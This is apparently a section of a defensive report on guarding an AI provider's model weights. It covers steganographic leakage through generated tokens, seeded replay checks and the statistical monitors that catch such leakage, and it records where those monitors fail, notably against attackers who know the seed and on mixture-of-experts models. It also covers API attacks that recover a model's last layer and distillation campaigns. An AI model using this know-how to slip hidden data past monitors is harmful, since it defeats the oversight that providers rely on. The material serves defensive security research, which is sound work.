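The server could reach these limits for the narrow outputs only by ignoring the customers' questions. A yes/no service that sent encrypted weights as its answers would be wrong about half the time, and customers would soon complain. A careful attacker would therefore alter only the answers to close cases. If one case in 20 is close enough that nobody would object to either answer, leaking the weights through a yes/no service would take about 220 years.

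Many business uses already need only a short answer. A bank wants to know whether a payment looks fraudulent, and an online forum wants to know whether a post breaks its rules. A hospital may want a model to choose the billing code for a treatment, and a shop may want customer letters sorted by department. A search engine can have a model rank results it already holds, and a customer-service system can have one pick from 1,000 prewritten replies. Chat assistants, translators and coding tools cannot work this way, and they are probably what most members of the public want from an AI service.

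Forms with several fields fall between these cases. Developers can specify an output schema, which defines the fields an answer must contain and the values each may take. A date within a ten-year range carries about 12 bits, and an amount under $10,000, given to the cent, carries about 20. A schema with only such fields still carries little information. A field for a 50-word explanation would add about 67 bits in natural prose and much more if nobody checks that the words make sense.

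Restricting customers to narrow answers limits the hidden data in each answer but doesn't reduce it per token. A "yes" is one token and can carry 1 bit, the same as an average token of prose. If customers used the reference service's whole output for yes/no answers, it would send 10^12 of them a day and could leak the weights in 8 days. The provider therefore also has to limit the number of answers. Narrow answers help with tasks where the model can reason at length inside the isolated network and send out only its conclusion.

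Under a hard cap, this greatly affects how many customers a provider can serve. The 254 kbit/s link that would take a year to leak the weights could carry about 1.4 million 500-token plain-text answers a day, or 2.2 billion 10-bit answers, slightly more than the reference service's daily total. The 10-bit answers would have to leave in the order in which the requests arrived, because a request number would take more bits than the answer.

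### Acceptable rates for long and short secrets

Some leakage is unavoidable, so the provider has to decide how much to accept. The US Defense Department faced the same question with computers that handled data at several levels of secrecy. Its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (1985) cover this question in a chapter called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*.

The guideline classes a channel of more than 100 bits a second as "high", because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Channels below 1 bit a second are acceptable in most settings. Where possible, a system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in ten seconds. The guideline describes these limits as a compromise, because slowing a covert channel often slows the system for honest users too.

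| Leak rate | Time for the 1 TB weights | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | 2,500 years | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 bit a second | 250,000 years | 4.3 minutes |
| 1 bit in ten seconds | 2.5 million years | 43 minutes |

The limits are far stricter than necessary to protect the weights if they apply to the whole boundary. The hard cap that protects the weights for a year is about 2,500 times the guideline's "high" rate. Even the "acceptable" rate is much too fast to protect a cryptographic key.

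The limits are also misleading if a provider applies them to each conversation separately. An answer that carries 1 hidden bit per token at 50 tokens a second leaks 50 bits a second, only half the "high" rate. But the reference service has about 231,000 answers in progress at once, and together they would leak 11.6 million bits a second. Even if each conversation leaked only 1 bit a second, the full weights would leak in about 400 days.

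*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) explains why one rate cannot serve for both kinds of secret. Engineers usually measure a channel by its capacity, the highest average rate it can sustain over an unlimited time. The paper gives the example of a channel that takes 1 unit of time to send the first bit, 2 for the second, 4 for the third, and keeps doubling. Its capacity is zero because the average rate keeps falling towards zero, yet it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 units.

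They conclude that capacity is a fair measure for very long files, but that for short messages a designer must also consider how many bits can get out and how accurately they arrive. The weights are a very long file, so a provider can protect them by limiting the average rate. That limit does not protect the short secrets that pass through an inference server, including users' data. For example, 54 yes/no answers to one customer can carry a 16-digit card number from another customer's prompt.

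## Checking answers by recomputing them

A fixed format does not restrict an answer's wording, and ordinary filters restrict it very little. The outbound guard can apply pattern rules, such as a ban on random-looking strings, and can also look for text that nobody would plausibly write. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposed passing everything that leaves the data centre through a small language model. This model would measure the text's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts each next token, and the provider would block or flag anything with a high score. Raw weights written out as characters would score very high.

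Such a filter can make many mistakes and still be useful. Karvonen calculated that 2 TB of weights would take 20,000 days to leak through 100 MB of flagged text a day, so the provider could let that much through. But neither pattern rules nor a perplexity filter can stop an attacker who hides data in natural-looking text, because that text is as predictable as an honest answer. A reader of the proposal added that a provider with a small model at the boundary would do better to use it to compress the answers, as Greenblatt had suggested, because compression allows a hard limit on the number of bits that leave the network.

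### How a seed fixes the answer

To find data hidden in the wording, the provider has to know which words an uncompromised server would have chosen. The server chooses words using random-looking numbers, which a program derives from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers, so a trusted machine with the same model, prompt, settings and seed can repeat the choice.

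Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 60%, "large" 30% and "huge" 10%. The software assigns each word a range between 0 and 1, so that "big" covers 0 to 0.6, "large" 0.6 to 0.9 and "huge" 0.9 to 1. If the seed produces the random number 0.35 at this position, the server has to write "big". A server that writes "large" has departed from the calculation, even though that word would also make sense to a reader. The popular inference program vLLM instead adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, but the seed fixes that result too.

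Rinberg and colleagues built their replay check on this principle. A trusted log records each prompt and answer with the seed, settings and model version. A separate verification server picks some answers at random, without revealing which, and recomputes them. The security team then investigates any large discrepancies.

The verification server reads the prompt and the finished answer in one pass and works out which token the seed should produce at each position, given the text before it. It doesn't generate its own answer because a single different word would change everything after it. Both machines also have to use the same random number at the same position. Some programs, such as Ollama, may skip a random number when only one candidate token is left, so the two machines would use different numbers at later positions. The provider can prevent this by computing each number directly from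 the seed and the token's position.

### Why honest machines disagree

Machines that are working correctly and have not been tampered with sometimes get different answers because computers round their results, so a mismatch does not always point to a fault or an attack. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. AI chips add up long lists of numbers, and the order of the additions can change from one run to the next.

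The order often depends on how many requests a chip processes together in a batch, which changes with traffic. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues attribute the varying answers to rounding combined with these changing batches. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and type of chips also matter, and a small difference early in a reasoning model's output can lead to a different chain of thought.

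*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Thinking Machines, explains that answers vary even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable token. The company generated 1,000 answers to the same prompt at this setting and got 80 different versions, all of which began with the same 102 tokens.

Rounding matters only where two tokens are nearly tied. In the example, a tiny shift in the boundary between "big" and "large" can change the word if the seed yields 0.5995, but not if it yields 0.35. Rinberg and colleagues requested 1,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with the same prompt and seed and mapped where they diverged. At about 95% of the points on the map, every answer that reached that point continued with the same token. The figure was 99.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on a machine they controlled, which suggests that much of the variation comes from conditions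 in a busy data centre.

A provider could remove the variation by processing every request alone, but Gond and colleagues say that this severely reduces how many requests a server can handle. Thinking Machines wrote software that gives the same result in any batch, but it needs about 60% more computation, according to Rinberg and colleagues. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* finds that common inference programs can already produce exactly repeatable results at normal speed, provided that the verifier has the right information about the original run. If this works in a large service, an attacker could no longer pass off altered tokens as rounding errors. But the provider would need a trustworthy record of how the inference server grouped its requests, and that record would normally come from the inference server itself.

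### Scoring a mismatch

Until then, the verifier has to judge whether rounding could explain a mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues call their measure the fixed-seed sampling likelihood. It is the probability that an honest machine with the same seed would return the token the user received, given the usual rounding noise. For the method that places tokens along a line, they estimate it as

L = Φ((b − u) / s) − Φ((a − u) / s)

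where a and b are the ends of the token's section of the line, u is the number from the seed and s is the typical size of the noise. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a bell-shaped random quantity falls below a given value. With s = 0.001 and u = 0.5995, "big" has a likelihood of 69% and "large" 31%, so the verifier would accept either. With u = 0.35, the likelihood of "large" is practically zero.

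These likelihoods also limit how much data an attacker can hide (the paper's Theorem 5.1). The surprise of a token is −log2(L) bits. A token with a likelihood of 50% has a surprise of 1 bit, and one that an honest server is certain to return has none. Suppose the verifier flags every answer whose average surprise exceeds r bits per token. An answer of ℓ tokens then passes only if an honest server would produce it with a probability of at least 2^(−rℓ). Since probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, at most 2^(rℓ) different answers can pass. The receiver can therefore learn at most rℓ bits from an answer that passes, or r bits per token.

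With r = 0.1 and ℓ = 500, the limit is 50 bits per answer. An attacker would have a probability of at most 2^(−206) of sending a 256-bit key in one such answer. But six answers would be enough to carry the key.

The bound is strong because it holds however the attacker hides the data, even if the receiver knows both the seed and the model's probabilities. It doesn't determine how low the provider can set r. A very low limit would flag many honest answers, so the provider has to measure the noise in its particular service to find a workable limit.

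### How much room the check leaves

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters to find a limit on how much information an attacker could hide in answers that pass the check. They generated honest answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts and counted how many different tokens the verifier would have accepted at each position. That count limits the number of bits an attacker can hide there. They did not simulate a particular attacker, because a limit based on one attack might not hold against a cleverer one.

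The likelihood score alone did not work well enough, because about 0.1% of honest tokens on Qwen3-30B-A3B got the worst possible score. The team added a second test based on a token's rank, which is its place when the model's possible next tokens are ordered from most to least probable. A token with a good score is "safe". A token with a bad score is "suspicious" if it ranks near the top and "dangerous" if it doesn't.

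For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited an attacker to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, a slowdown of more than 200 times. The paper gives the share of honest tokens the check wrongly flags as 10^-2 in one place and 10^-2% in another. The second figure, one token in 10,000, matches the team's other descriptions of the result. At that rate, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token, compared with more than 99% at one in 100.

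The slowdown is also less impressive than it sounds, because it is measured against the 17 bits per token of a server that sends gibberish, which a perplexity filter would catch. Half a percent of 17 bits is 0.085 bits per token, about a twelfth of what an attacker can hide in natural-looking text. At that rate, the leak in the reference case would take 94 days instead of 8. In the team's example, 1,000 "Gb" of weights leave in 1.25 days at 800 GB a day, which is correct only if "Gb" means gigabytes, since 1,000 gigabits would take less than four hours.

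Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the check only slightly less effective. The team did not test prompts as long as those of coding agents, which often exceed 50,000 tokens.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) extends the scoring method to let customers check that a provider is running the model it advertises. Its Token-DiFR method compares the tokens a customer received with those a trusted copy of the model predicts from the same seed. It works with standard inference software and reliably detects a misconfigured server using 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, or 10 to 20 answers of 500 tokens each. At that sample size, it evaluates the batch as a whole and can't identify which answer was wrong.

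A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares intermediate values from the model's calculation. It doesn't need the seed and can detect some small deviations using only a single token. But a compromised server could run the model correctly and then return a different token, so this method alone would not catch hidden data. *DiFR* recommends using both methods where a provider needs the most confidence.

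A mismatch does not show what caused it. In *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, Token-DiFR wrongly flagged honest servers that stored each weight in 4 bits, for all three of the small models tested, because the trusted copy used full precision. A provider that checks its own service can avoid this by using the same version for serving and checking, but it will see similar false alarms if it updates one before the other.

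### Pooling evidence across answers

A patient attacker can keep every answer within the range of honest variation, so the provider has to combine weak evidence from many answers to catch them. But repeatedly testing honest traffic will eventually produce a false alarm by chance. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, daily testing will produce one about every three years on average.

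Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues solve this with a method that works like a bet. For each answer, the monitor records whether a certain event occurred, such as a mismatch at a position where the top two tokens were not close to a tie. The monitor starts with one unit of evidence. After each answer, it multiplies its evidence by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, q is the highest plausible rate of the event in honest traffic, and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor chooses λ from earlier answers only.

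If q is 10% and λ is 2, each answer with the event multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and each answer without it multiplies the evidence by 0.8. In honest traffic, the event occurs in 10% of answers, so the average factor is exactly 1 and the evidence does not grow on average. If an attack raises the rate to 40%, the evidence grows by about a third per answer and passes 200 after about 19 answers.

The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 200. When traffic is honest, the bet is at best fair, so the chance that the evidence ever reaches 200 is at most 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. The team allows another 0.5% for having estimated q too low, which limits the chance of any false alarm during the monitor's lifetime to 1%. Statisticians call this kind of running bet an e-process.

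The choice of event matters because between 41% and 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one simple mismatch. The monitor therefore averages seven bets run side by side. The first counts any mismatch, and each of the others ignores more of the mismatches at near ties, which rounding can easily explain.

A companion paper by the same team, due in December 2026, adjusts the threshold for individual token scores so that false alarms are equally common in predictable and unpredictable text. Its test for whole answers controls errors only when run once, so a provider could not repeat it indefinitely with the same guarantee.

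### Attackers with and without the seed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models against two kinds of attacker. Both control the inference server and know the model, the prompt and the detector, but only one knows the seed. The team calibrated the monitor on 250 honest answers per model, then drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers from a separate set. In the attack streams, every answer carried hidden data.

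| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Without the seed: hidden bits per token | Without the seed: median answers until alarm | With the seed: hidden bits per token | With the seed: streams flagged within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.10 | 6 | 0.007 / 0.018 / 0.036 | 0% / 46% / 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.18 | 9 | 0.010 / 0.026 / 0.047 | 6% / 100% / 100% |
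| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.16 | 10 | 0.010 / 0.024 / 0.046 | 0% / 0% / 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.12 | 14 | 0.007 / 0.017 / 0.030 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The monitor detected the attacker without the seed in every stream, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on honest streams. How well it detected the attacker with the seed depended on the model. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never detected a leak of 0.03 bits per token. On OLMoE-1B-7B, it missed 98% of streams at 0.046 bits per token, a rate that would leak the reference weights in 172 days.

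The two models on which the monitor failed also have the noisiest honest traffic. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A small rounding difference may have a larger effect in these models by sending a token to a different part. The team offers this only as a hypothesis, since the four models also differ in other ways. But many large models use this design, so the monitor may fail for other providers too.

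A large provider might do better than these figures suggest. The monitor ran for only 250 answers, and the reference service would check that many in under two minutes if it sampled one answer in 10,000. The honest rates were also measured on only 125 answers. Even if an event had never appeared in those answers, the team's formula would have put its rate as high as 5.6%. With 125,000 answers, that figure falls to 0.006%. More data would not help where honest traffic really is that noisy, because an attack that stays below the honest rate produces no evidence.

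Other conditions of the experiment probably favoured the defender. The servers handled one request at a time, so changing batches added no noise, and prompts were at most 512 tokens. However, the measured attacks required the receiver to get token probabilities along with the text. A provider that doesn't return them would block those attacks and leave only slower ones.

The seed makes a large difference, so keeping it from the inference server is worth trying. An ordinary server needs the seed because it chooses each token. The provider could move that choice to a small, isolated device that receives the probabilities and returns the token. The provider would still need the replay check, since the inference server would calculate the probabilities.

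Rinberg and colleagues prove a tighter limit on leakage for servers that cannot predict the random numbers. If a fraction p of positions have more than one acceptable token, and each of these has at most q acceptable tokens, an attacker can leak little more than p × log2(q) bits per token. With two acceptable tokens at 5% of positions, that is 0.05 bits per token. The proof assumes that the server has time for only a limited number of attempts at each answer, which the provider can enforce with a deadline.

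### The comparison with the earlier rule

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also applied the classifier of Rinberg and colleagues to the same streams, where it apparently performed very poorly. It flagged 98% of the honest streams for Llama-3.2-3B and all of them for the other models. It missed every stream from the attacker who did not have the seed.

Most of the false alarms come from the threshold that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose for the comparison, which triggers an alarm at the first token classified as dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues classify tokens but let the provider decide how many flags justify an alarm. A stream of 250 answers contained roughly 50,000 to 110,000 tokens. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged only one token in 10,000, it would flag 5 to 11 tokens in an honest stream on average, and almost every stream would set off the alarm.

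A provider therefore cannot treat a single dangerous token as proof of an attack. It also cannot ignore suspicious tokens, because all of the attacker's mismatches fell into that category. With the rank limit at eight, if the provider acted only on dangerous tokens, an attacker could send about 3 bits per token, far more than 0.085. To get near the lower figure, the provider would also have to count suspicious tokens and respond when there were more than usual.

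The comparison does not show how well the older score would work with a sensible pooling method. It also does not contradict Theorem 5.1, which limits how much can leak in answers that pass but not how long an alarm takes to sound. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues plan to build their next monitor directly on the likelihood score, which they expect to detect slower leaks.

### Choosing which answers to pool

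The attack streams in the experiment were ideal for the monitor because every answer in them was altered. In a real service, an attacker might alter only the answers sent to a few accounts or produced by a few machines. If one answer in 1,000 carried hidden data, a monitor for the whole service would detect almost no change, but the data would leak a thousand times more slowly.

Rinberg and colleagues argue that no single way of pooling is right, because the defender doesn't know where the altered answers will be. A provider could run separate monitors for machines, accounts and regions, but each would add a risk of a false alarm. With 1,000 independently calibrated monitors, a 1% risk for each means up to ten false alarms on average.

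The provider can largely fix this by raising the alarm threshold. If 1,000 monitors share one calibration, raising it from 200 to 200,000 keeps the overall risk at 1%. The delay grows much less than the threshold because the evidence multiplies with each answer. If the evidence of an attack would reach 200 after 10 checked answers, it would reach 200,000 after about 23.

The provider also needs a plan for responding to an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues suggest first lowering the output limits for the accounts or machines involved, then isolating the machines and examining their software. A provider could also hold each answer back until it passes the check, and generate it again if it fails. This would stop altered answers from leaving, but the provider would have to check every answer, and the check would delay each one.

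### What the provider has to trust

The replay check protects the weights only if the attacker does not also control the log, the seeds, the sample or the verifier. If the inference server wrote the log, it could record an honest answer and send a different one. The outbound guard is a better place for the log because every answer passes through it in its final form. The inbound guard can record the prompt and issue the seed. A server that could choose seeds, or restart an answer until it got a convenient one, could influence the wording and still pass the check. Rinberg and colleagues also advise against letting users set the seed.

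The guard should select the sample only after an answer has left. An attacker who could predict the selection would alter only the answers that nobody was going to check. Selecting afterwards also protects privacy, since the guard can keep one answer in 10,000 and immediately delete the rest. However, investigators cannot go back through the deleted answers after an alarm.

The verification server holds a copy of the weights, so they could also leak from there. But if it checks 200,000 answers a day and sends out only one bit for each, leaking the reference weights would take about 110,000 years.

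To reproduce the inference server's results, the verifier needs the same model and nearly the same software and chips, so a back door in a shared component could compromise both machines. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verifier on an older version of the code or on protected hardware, or using several verifiers run by separate teams. Different equipment makes a shared weakness less likely, but it also causes more mismatches when nothing is wrong, which makes an attack easier to hide. A provider that expects attacks by a state should probably use independent equipment for at least one verifier and accept the extra mismatches.

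The guarantees also do not cover side channels. The check covers an answer's length, because the marker that ends an answer is a token, but not its timing. It also passes every genuine answer, including those a customer collects to train an imitation of the model.

The limit on false alarms also depends on stable traffic. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues assume that the prompts, model, chips and software stay the same as during calibration. In a public service, they rarely do for long, and outsiders could deliberately send prompts that produce more mismatches. The provider would have to recalibrate after each important change, using traffic from servers it knows are uncompromised. If an attacker is already altering answers during recalibration, those answers become part of the baseline.

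### The computing cost

Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it because the verifier needs only the prefill stage, which Rinberg and colleagues put at three to five times the speed of generation for short texts. But the verifier also has to read the prompt, which may be much longer than the answer.

The estimates below assume that each answer has 500 tokens and follows a 1,000-token prompt, and that one group of chips can read 10,000 tokens a second or write 2,500. On these assumptions, the reference service itself would need about 6,900 groups.

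| Share of answers checked | Answers checked per day | Tokens to read per day | Groups of chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 billion | 3 trillion | about 3,500 |
| 1% | 20 million | 30 billion | about 35 |
| 0.01% | 200,000 | 300 million | 1, in use a third of the time |

Checking every answer would increase the computing bill by about half, but checking a small sample adds almost nothing to it. If an attacker alters 1% of answers, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered answer, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one verification chip for every 200,000 inference chips would detect such an attacker with 99.9999% confidence.

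That estimate covers only the chance of picking altered answers. The verifier may not recognise those answers as altered, as the results for the attacker with the seed show, so a provider should check more than the minimum. This is feasible because checking 1% of answers would add about 35 groups to the existing 6,900.

Agents' answers take more compute to check. With prompts of 75,000 tokens, a sample of 200,000 answers would take about 17 groups instead of one. The provider also has to reproduce any shortcuts it uses to speed up generation. In some forms of speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts any that are likely enough, even if it would have generated a different one. Unless the verifier repeats the small model's drafts, it has to accept more tokens at each position, which lets an attacker hide more data in the choice of token.

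## What honest answers reveal about the model

A replay check passes every genuine answer, but customers can still learn about the model from those answers. With enough of them, a customer can calculate a small part of the weights or train another model to answer similarly. Neither method requires an accomplice on the server. Researchers who tried the calculation in 2024 recovered a single layer. Training on the answers, known as distillation, worries developers more, and one American company attributed over 150 million exchanges to a single campaign in 2026.

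### Calculating part of the weights

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, using only the public API.

A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the open model LLaMA 65B, it has 8,192 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

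This difference in length makes the attack possible. Suppose the hidden state had two numbers and the vocabulary five tokens, so that every set of five scores was a mixture of the same two columns of W. After collecting the scores for two different prompts, an attacker could write the scores for any third prompt as a combination of the first two. With a real model, the attacker sends thousands of prompts and counts how many sets of scores are independent of each other. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the true length of its hidden state (its "width"). The same calculation yields W multiplied by an unknown square matrix, because the attacker can't tell how the columns were mixed.

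No commercial API that the team knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The attacker adds a large bias to four tokens, which puts them in the top five with the token that was already most likely. The attacker then subtracts the bias to get their scores relative to that token, and repeats this with the next four.

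| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the team not to publish the last two. The attack was cheap but recovered only a small part of the model. In LLaMA 65B, for example, the last layer holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, whose calculations are non-linear, and knew of no immediate practical use for the stolen layer.

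After the team warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing requests that use both the bias and log-probabilities. Withholding the log-probabilities makes the attack roughly ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it if users can still set the bias, because an attacker can find out how much bias each token needs to become the most likely.

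The guarded service described earlier would block the published attack, since its records have no field for a bias or for probabilities. A customer could still estimate probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, but measuring a 1% probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 answers, and most words in the vocabulary are far less likely than that. Selling embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, would be riskier for the provider. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) is about stealing commercial embedding models.

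### Training an imitation

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. They collect the large model's answers to many prompts, discard the bad ones and train a "student" model to predict each token of the remaining answers. A competitor can do the same with answers bought through an API.

A student model learns more from each token if its training data also includes the large model's probabilities. If the large model gave "big" 60%, "large" 30% and "huge" 10%, the student learns about three words at once. Without the probabilities, it gets only the word the large model picked and needs more examples to learn the same thing. Withholding the probabilities therefore slows distillation but doesn't prevent it.

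Competitors also use answers in less direct ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that made its Claude models grade other answers, so that a student model could learn by trial and error from the grades. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February 2026 that Chinese companies had moved on to multi-stage methods combining synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences.

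### The campaigns developers have reported

Google has cited an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Anthropic has published much larger figures. The table gives its own counts of exchanges, each made up of a prompt and its answer. The June figures come from SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, and the September figures from The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

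| Disclosed in 2026 | Company accused | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 24,000 for all three February campaigns | Not given |
| February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | As above | Not given |
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | As above | Not given |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June |
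| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | May to July |
| September | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | Not given | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 273 | June to mid-July |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Not given | 20 days in March and April |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts should not be added together.

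Anthropic says it identified the companies in the February cases from internet addresses, request metadata and, sometimes, evidence from other providers. It expressed high confidence, but SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports controls on chip exports to China. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called a similar White House claim "pure slander".

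A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), supports the general accusation. It names six companies and puts the total at billions of tokens. Its details need some caution, though, because it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, and GPT-5 came out months after R1.

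The number of answers the developers collected is better known than how much their student models gained from them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely.

### Why a cap sized for the weights does little

A hard cap on output protects the weights because they are so large, but the answers needed to train a student model take up much less space. At 500 tokens per answer, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 76 billion tokens, or 300 GB of text. Over three months, that is less than a thousandth of the reference service's output, so a cap loose enough for the service to operate would not stop anyone from collecting that many answers.

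Even the link that would take a year to carry the weights offers limited protection, because it can carry about 1.4 million answers a day. A competitor that bought all of that capacity could match the number of answers in DeepSeek's February campaign in under three hours, MiniMax's in ten days and Alibaba's in 110 days. At 5,000 tokens per answer, matching Alibaba's would take three years. A cap this tight could therefore slow the largest campaigns, but it would also block more than 99.9% of the reference service's traffic.

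Compressing the answers at the boundary does not stop a competitor from training a student model on them, because the gateway restores the full text before the customer receives it. The student model can start learning from the first few thousand good answers, whereas the first few gigabytes of a weights file are of little use on their own.

Narrow outputs protect the model better. Someone who collects a million fraud verdicts can use them to train a fraud detector, but not a general assistant.

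### Account limits, identity checks and hidden reasoning

The provider can limit how much output each account receives. On its busiest day, the Alibaba campaign averaged roughly 860 exchanges per account, if all 3,500 accounts were active. The earlier example limit of 100,000 output tokens per account allows 200 answers of 500 tokens, so the same traffic would have needed about 15,000 accounts. Needing that many accounts is an obstacle, but Anthropic says a single reseller managed more than 20,000 at once. The campaign disclosed in June averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary customer's use.

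Limits therefore work better when the provider can recognise related accounts. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. In an isolated service, this analysis belongs at the gateway, which has the account information. Encrypting prompts so that only the guards can read them gives users more privacy, but it prevents the gateway from comparing wording, though it can still compare payments and timing.

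Some collection methods avoid these patterns. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and displayed the answers as those of its own model, Kimi, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Real customers wrote these prompts, so they are as varied as any other customers'. Unwire.hk reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data suppliers.

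Identity checks make false accounts more expensive. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it has tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most. But checking the account holder doesn't reveal who receives the answers through a reseller. Identity checks would work better for a restricted service with a few hundred known customers under contract.

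Keeping a model's reasoning inside the isolated network withholds the most useful training material, because a student model that sees the intermediate steps can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. However, customers can ask the model to write similar steps in its visible answer. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Alibaba's operators made Claude write out its internal reasoning first by adding a fixed instruction to every request. A guard cannot block all worked steps, because people who ask for help with mathematics want them.

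The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. Anthropic is developing safeguards with the same aim and hopes they will not degrade the service for legitimate customers. But a provider that wrongly suspected a hospital would deliberately give it worse answers without telling it. The agencies add that the distilling companies already test answers for signs of such countermeasures. In a service with replay checks, the trusted log would have to record each alteration, or the verifier would mistake it for an attack.

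### Stolen weights and copied behaviour

A thief with the complete weights file can run the model at full strength, examine its inner workings and train away its safeguards. A distiller, who trains a weaker model on the stronger one's answers, has to pay for chips, data and training. The distilled model may do well on the tasks the distiller asked about and much worse on others. It also falls behind when the provider releases a better model. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

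Neither a stolen copy nor a distilled one can be relied on to keep the original's safeguards, and Anthropic considers distilled models unlikely to retain them. But safeguards on the original can restrict what a distiller learns, because a distilled model cannot copy an answer that the original refuses to give. Infobae reports that Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, found its defences too hard to get past and turned to the older Opus 4.6. A thief with Fable's weights could have attacked those defences offline for as long as they liked.

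Distillation still weakens the case for strict isolation. Isolating servers requires guards, slows agents and loses customers, yet competitors can partly copy the advantage it protects through the public service. The US agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. SCSP cites scores of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. If K3 owes most of its score to Fable's answers, Anthropic lost much of its commercial lead without anyone stealing its weights. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues left open the similar question of whether attacks like theirs threatened developers more than distillation already did.

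The scores cannot show how much K3 owes to Fable. SCSP stresses that convergence does not prove causation and that Chinese companies have made their own real engineering advances. Its chart also shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models widening from about 3 points in January 2025 to about 9 in November, when the agencies say the campaigns were under way.

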